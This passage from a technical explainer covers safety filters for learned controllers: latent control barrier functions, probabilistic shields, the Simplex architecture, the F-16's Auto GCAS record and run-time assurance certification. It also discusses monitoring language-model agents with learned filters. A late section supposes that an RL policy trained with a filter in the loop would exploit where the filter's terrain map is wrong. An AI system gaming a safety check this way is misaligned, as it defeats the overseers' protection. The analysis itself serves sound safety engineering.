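| Steers to goal, ignores obstacles | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Steers to goal, avoids obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| RL policy without penalty | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| RL policy with penalty | 82% | 89% | 100% |

All 141 states lay inside both filters' learned safe sets, so a valid filter would have scored 100% in every row. The filter with the learned model fell well short, probably because the errors in its model and in its CBF added up. The state-action filter failed from five states with one of the policies. It took under 5 ms per decision, compared with 33 ms for a predictive controller with a 20-step horizon, which had no violations. Training needed a million samples, and collecting them on a real vehicle would have meant many violations.

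### Learning what counts as failure

For the bag of sweets, even the failure set has no formula, but a person can label images by whether sweets have spilled. Latent safety filters learn from these labels. A world model, a network trained on recordings of the robot, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how actions change that state. A second network, the margin function, learns from the labels to output positive values for safe latent states and negative values for failures. RL then computes a reachability value and a fallback policy in the latent space.

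Early latent filters switched to the fallback policy whenever the value was too low. This prevented spills but often stopped the robot from finishing its task. A CBF-style filter makes smaller corrections, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that classifier labels don't suit it. A margin defined as distance falls steadily from 1 m to zero as a robot approaches a crate, whereas a classifier's output may stay near its maximum until just before contact and then drop abruptly. The filter compares actions by how much they lower the value, so with a classifier's output nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment.

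Nakamura and colleagues support this with a theorem about the steepest slope of each function. If L_ℓ is the steepest slope of the margin function and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can spread two nearby states apart, the steepest slope of the value function is at most

L_ℓ · max(1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)),

provided that γL_f is below 1. They conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin function. The theorem actually proves the converse, that a smooth margin is sufficient, so the evidence that it is necessary comes from the experiments. With γ = 0.99, the condition also excludes systems in which nearby states can separate by more than about 1% per step.

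The remedy uses the same labels but adds a penalty that pushes the margin function towards a constant slope between safe and failed examples. It also trains the value function on equal shares of actions from the fallback policy and the task policy. Previously, most of the actions came from the fallback policy, although the filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions.

In a simulated driving task, the slope penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 per step. The unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 41% of 100 runs. Both the switching filter and the CBF-style filter raised this to 100%, but the CBF-style filter's average correction was 45% smaller than the switching filter's. The hardware test used a robot arm, a bag of sweets and a policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The table shows the results of 60 trials per method, 20 from each of three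 starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF-style, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF-style, with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The better filter doubled the success rate. Its safety record is less conclusive, because from one of the three starting positions the unfiltered policy never spilled either. The 40 trials from the other two positions are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 7%. All the stalls with this filter came from a single starting position, where its corrections sometimes led to situations that were absent from the policy's training.

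Nakamura and colleagues state that their method can't give a formal guarantee because the latent state, its predicted motion and the value function are all learned. The method also assumes that every failure is visible in the image. If the bag tears on the side facing away from the cameras, the tear won't be labeled as a failure and the filter won't detect it.

### Checking what the network learned

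Engineers can recover part of a guarantee by checking the network after training. Neural-network verification software bounds the network's output over a whole box of states, and these bounds can prove that the CBF condition holds throughout the box. The proof covers only the verified boxes, so the filter also has to keep the system inside them. The check still needs a reliable model of how the system moves.

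The number of sample points needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the condition holds at a sample point by a margin of 0.2, and the checked quantity changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the condition also holds everywhere within 0.02 of that point. Covering six variables, each with a range of one unit, then takes 25⁶, or about 244 million, sample points. He and colleagues add that the maximum rate of change is itself hard to estimate for a neural network, and harder still when the system's motion is unknown.

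Conformal prediction replaces this exhaustive check with a statistical one. An engineer records the learned predictor's largest error in each of 99 new runs and takes the largest of these as a safety margin. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its error stays within the margin with probability at least 99%. But installing a filter with this margin changes where the robot goes, so the next run may not come from the same conditions. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* similarly estimates a probabilistic bound on the error in a network's reachability values and shrinks the safe set accordingly.

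In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) include uncertainty in the definition of the safe set, which is a set in which the system can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm resembles the fixed-point calculation for shields, but it estimates the probabilities from data. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. This lets them use regularised least squares, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to estimate the chance of staying in the set.

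The algorithm subtracts a margin from the estimated chance of staying in the set, and this margin is large where data are scarce. Suppose ε is 5%, N is 1, and the estimated chance is 99%. The state remains in the set if the margin is 3 percentage points, but if it is 10 points, the algorithm removes the state until more data arrive.

A set chosen this way may look safe partly by luck, because the algorithm searched for a set that fits the data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the final set with fresh data from independent runs. If the set passes, it has the stated property with a chosen confidence. The property covers only N steps, and their online shield uses N = 1, so risk can add up over a long run, as it does with probabilistic shields.

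The shield was tested on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without leaving a permitted range. With the RL algorithm DQN, the number of training runs without an unsafe step rose from 9 of 30 to 30 of 30, and the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With another algorithm, SARSA, safety improved by the same amount, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, perhaps because the shield blocked the fast movements needed to climb.

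This is good evidence that the shield works in this task, but the theorem doesn't explain the result. The theorem requires features that vary smoothly with the state, so the probabilities must vary smoothly too. But the car's motion is deterministic, so the probability of landing in a given region jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting state changes. The experiments also used a hand-tuned confidence margin instead of the theoretical one.

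### Filters for text-generating systems

A language model that books travel or drives a car has no equations of motion and no formula for harm. Developers usually guard such a system with a classifier that flags harmful output and makes the system refuse to act. In control terms, the classifier checks for the failure set, and refusal is the only fallback action. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) argues that harm often develops over several steps and that refusal is not always safe. For example, a driving assistant that refuses to answer as its car approaches a crate does not apply the brakes.

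The paper instead proposes a safety filter trained with RL on the model's internal representation of the situation. The filter estimates whether a proposed output could lead to unavoidable harm later, and replaces risky outputs with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, the filter steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while largely preserving their performance. Like the latent filters for robots, this filter relies on learned values, so the results are experimental evidence and not a proof.

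*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the outputs meet the specification under the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such a proof applies only to the model, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the present state of the world in enough detail.

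The objection is convincing for broad notions of harm, since robotics researchers already have to give up formal guarantees when a robot handles a bag of sweets. It is weaker for narrow rules. A shield could enforce "Never spend more than £500 a month" without learning anything, because the rule has an exact formula and a purchasing agent's account records supply the state. "Never cause financial harm" has no exact formula, so a filter for it would have to learn from labelled examples.

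## The flight record of automatic safety overrides

The published robot trials of safety filters cover minutes or hours of operation, but the U.S. Air Force has flown fighters with an automatic safety override since 2014. The override follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. A monitor selects either the high-performance controller, which can be too complex to verify, or the high-assurance one, which is a simple fallback.

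In Sha's example, a fast, complicated, unverified routine sorts a list, and a check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, bubble sort, a slow routine simple enough to prove correct, sorts the list instead. The output is always right, however bad the fast routine is. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the paper's wider argument is that spending a budget on several different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions matters more.

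A machine can't undo a bad action, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still prevent a failure. The fallback must also be able to bring the machine to a state where it can remain safe. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests circles in which an aircraft can loiter. For a spacecraft, it suggests safe orbits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe fallback can be difficult to create, and proposes a version in which neither controller has to be proven safe.

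### One recovery manoeuvre

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter keeps pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the complex controller. The fallback is an autopilot with a single manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system works in four steps:

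1. It calculates the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, using its position, its motion and a model of how it flies.
2. It compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot flies the recovery. Otherwise the pilot keeps control.
4. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, the autopilot hands control back.

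Suppose an F-16 dives at 45° and 400 knots (206 m/s) over flat ground, and needs one second to roll upright. It loses about 146 m during the roll. It then pulls up at about 5 g. Gravity takes up 1 g of this, which leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards. The path is roughly a circle of radius v²/(4g), or 1,080 m, so the aircraft loses another 1,080 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 320 m, before it flies level. The system does nothing at 600 m above the ground. It takes over at about 460 m, the lowest height at which this manoeuvre works, plus the buffer.

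This is essentially the check used in model predictive shielding, with the roll and pull as the fallback. The system could wait longer if it planned the best escape for each situation. A pilot in a narrow valley might still be able to turn away when a straight climb would already hit the ridge, but Auto GCAS has to act while the climb would still clear it. However, engineers can verify one fixed manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their own training. A related system for preventing mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres, and experimental ground-avoidance designs for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more. A common rule in such designs is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then fly it.

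Auto GCAS is "latched", meaning that a recovery continues until the aircraft's actual course is clear of the ground. If the autopilot returned control as soon as the predicted recovery cleared the ground again, the aircraft would still be pointing downwards, and with an unconscious pilot it would need another recovery a moment later. The pilot can end a recovery at any time, and according to the U.S. Air Force, a disoriented pilot can also start one by hand.

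In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At first, the instructor could not tell whether the student or the autopilot had recovered the aircraft. *Point of Recovery* reports that the crew later found the answer in the recording of the cockpit display.

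### Why preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro gives three requirements for the system, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes this order as critical to the system's acceptance, although putting collision prevention last looks odd for a collision-avoidance system.

The first requirement exists because an override can itself destroy the aircraft. If the navigation unit fails and reports that up is down, a roll to "wings level" could leave the aircraft inverted, and the pull would take it into the ground. The automatic recovery therefore doesn't activate when a supporting subsystem has failed. It also stays off during aerial refuelling, at speeds too low to complete the manoeuvre, and when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Because the aircraft can still hit the ground in any of these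 conditions, Auto GCAS offers no unconditional guarantee for a whole flight, even with perfect predictions.

"Do not interfere" means that pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fight without the autopilot taking control. To quantify this, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers settled on a margin of 1.5 seconds, meaning that an activation counts as nuisance-free if waiting that much longer would have been too late. In the 45° dive above, the aircraft descends 146 m per second, so the system may act at most about 220 m above the height at which a recovery would barely clear the ground. Pilots who need to fly lower can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection, or turn the system off.

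Pilots' ability to switch the system off explains much of the ordering. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and then it would prevent no crashes. By contrast, a lift door that reopens for no reason is only an annoyance, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid trapping anyone. By Oh and colleagues' theorem, permissive filters are preferable because they don't reduce the achievable reward, and in the F-16 permissiveness also determines whether pilots leave the filter on.

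### Tests and saves

Before the Air Force installed the system, the development programme flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries, which Shapiro says took place "without a single failure". If these recoveries were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate would be at most about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. This is far stronger evidence than anything in the humanoid trials, though test crews choose their conditions and fly well-maintained aircraft.

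The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. The first save came within months, when the autopilot pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack just before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system, and its undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. In August 2026, the *Auto GCAS* page of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, listed a higher count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli subsidiary gave the same numbers when announcing a contract for Israel's F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

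These numbers are plausible. The Air Force had predicted from past accident rates that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s. The count is already above the prediction for lives and close to it for aircraft, with years of service left. Either the crashes it prevents were somewhat more common than expected, or some of the aircraft counted as saved would not have crashed. The 2016 case is as clear as such a case can be, since the pilot was unconscious and, by Shapiro's account, less than four seconds from death, though Lockheed Martin says that he woke during the recovery and pulled harder than the autopilot.

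### Learned agents in a fighter

Auto GCAS protects human pilots, while the closest flight evidence for learned controllers comes from the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 rebuilt to be flown by experimental software. The U.S. defence research agency DARPA used it to test machine-learning agents in dogfights as part of its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The first flights took place in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Less than three years earlier, such agents were flying only simulated F-16s. Agents from four companies flew within 17 hours, according to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*.

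The programme flew 21 test flights up to September 2023. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A flew against a real opponent that month. The U.S. Air Force calls these flights the first dogfights between AI and a human pilot within visual range. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Airworthiness engineers would normally want to re-examine an aircraft after changes on that scale.

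The X-62A could fly again quickly because its safety did not depend on the agents alone. The aircraft has a "safety trip" system, independent of the agents, which disengages the experimental software when the aircraft crosses a preset limit. An official from a related AFRL programme that uses the same aircraft told AFRL that the system's design was key to the pace of testing. The team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

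The official's statement is encouraging, but it is a summary that doesn't include how often the trips took over or how often an agent broke a rule of the exercise without reaching a trip limit. An agent that hit the trips on every flight could have the same clean safety record as one that never needed them. Even if the software had stayed the same throughout, 21 flights without an accident would be compatible with an accident rate of about 13% per flight.

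The agents flew again in 2024 with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. According to the U.S. Air Force, they manoeuvred in real time against a simulated threat, and nobody touched the cockpit controls. The event demonstrated confidence in the arrangement as a whole and added one flight to the statistics.

### Certifying the monitor and the fallback

Civil aviation has a much stricter standard. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which means less than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by flying, because it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers instead rely on design-time assurance, which is evidence from how they specified, built and checked the software. Neural networks fit this process poorly because nobody wrote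 down what each weight is for.

A standard from ASTM, a standards body, offers another route. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was meant to help an applicant show a civil aviation authority that an architecture of this kind constrains a drone's complex software. The title of the current version, F3269-21, is no longer restricted to drones. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex or unassured functions, which can include off-the-shelf software not developed to aerospace standards. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the earlier version to learned components. It allows for components that "may still contain surprises", as long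 as the architecture keeps these from affecting safety.

The monitor, the switch and the fallback, rather than the network, must then be shown to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment of the whole aircraft, just as ordinary flight software would. This is feasible because they are usually far simpler than the network. Following the standard does not by itself amount to certification, because the aviation authority still has to accept the evidence.

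The network's quality still matters, however. The accident rate from a hazard is roughly

how often the controller needs rescuing × the probability that a rescue fails.

To meet the one-in-a-billion limit, an override may fail at most once in 100 million attempts if the network needs it every 10 flight hours, or once in 100,000 attempts if the network needs it every 10,000 hours. Auto GCAS's 1,670 test recoveries are too few to demonstrate either rate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns that an override adds to confidence in the main controller but doesn't replace that confidence.

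The assessment also covers only the hazards that someone listed. A terrain monitor doesn't detect other aircraft, so a climb that avoids a hill could in principle lead into another aircraft. This is a reason to combine the F-16's ground and air systems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the related criticism that most safety filters for cars check whether the next manoeuvre avoids collisions, but not whether the car can still complete its route within its remaining budget.

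### Pilots, terrain and missing counts

Trained pilots need an override less often than most controllers would, because they want to avoid the ground and usually do so without help. If 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year, 12 saves in 12 years come to one per 120,000 flight hours. A policy that needed rescuing every 10 hours would give the same system 12,000 times as many chances to fail. The policy might also find the system's weak spots more often than chance would suggest. If flying low earns reward and the stored map shows a ridge 50 m too low, a policy trained with the filter in the loop has a strong incentive to fly exactly where the map is wrong.

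Avoiding the ground is also an unusually convenient safety constraint, because the ground doesn't move, surveyors have mapped it, and satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position on the map. SHIELD, the walking-robot filter, had to detect each pedestrian with a laser scanner and estimate their shape. The long flight record is therefore weak evidence that a safety filter can reliably avoid people.

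Even for fighters, Auto GCAS must be adapted to each new aircraft, because the recovery it predicts has to match that particular aircraft. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked a U.S. Air Force general to speed up the installation of Auto GCAS. The Taiwanese newspaper report *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) says that the United States released new flight-control software in July and that both sides are testing it.

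The largest gap in the record is that the published totals count only successes. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, including those in which the system was off or had disabled itself. A nuisance rate would require the number of unneeded recoveries. The Air Force has had this problem before. Auto GCAS already worked in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed that analysis in 2003, told Shapiro that it "did not have denominators". When he added the flying hours, the case for the system became clear. The denominators for the saves may also exist, since the system is required to record data about every activation.
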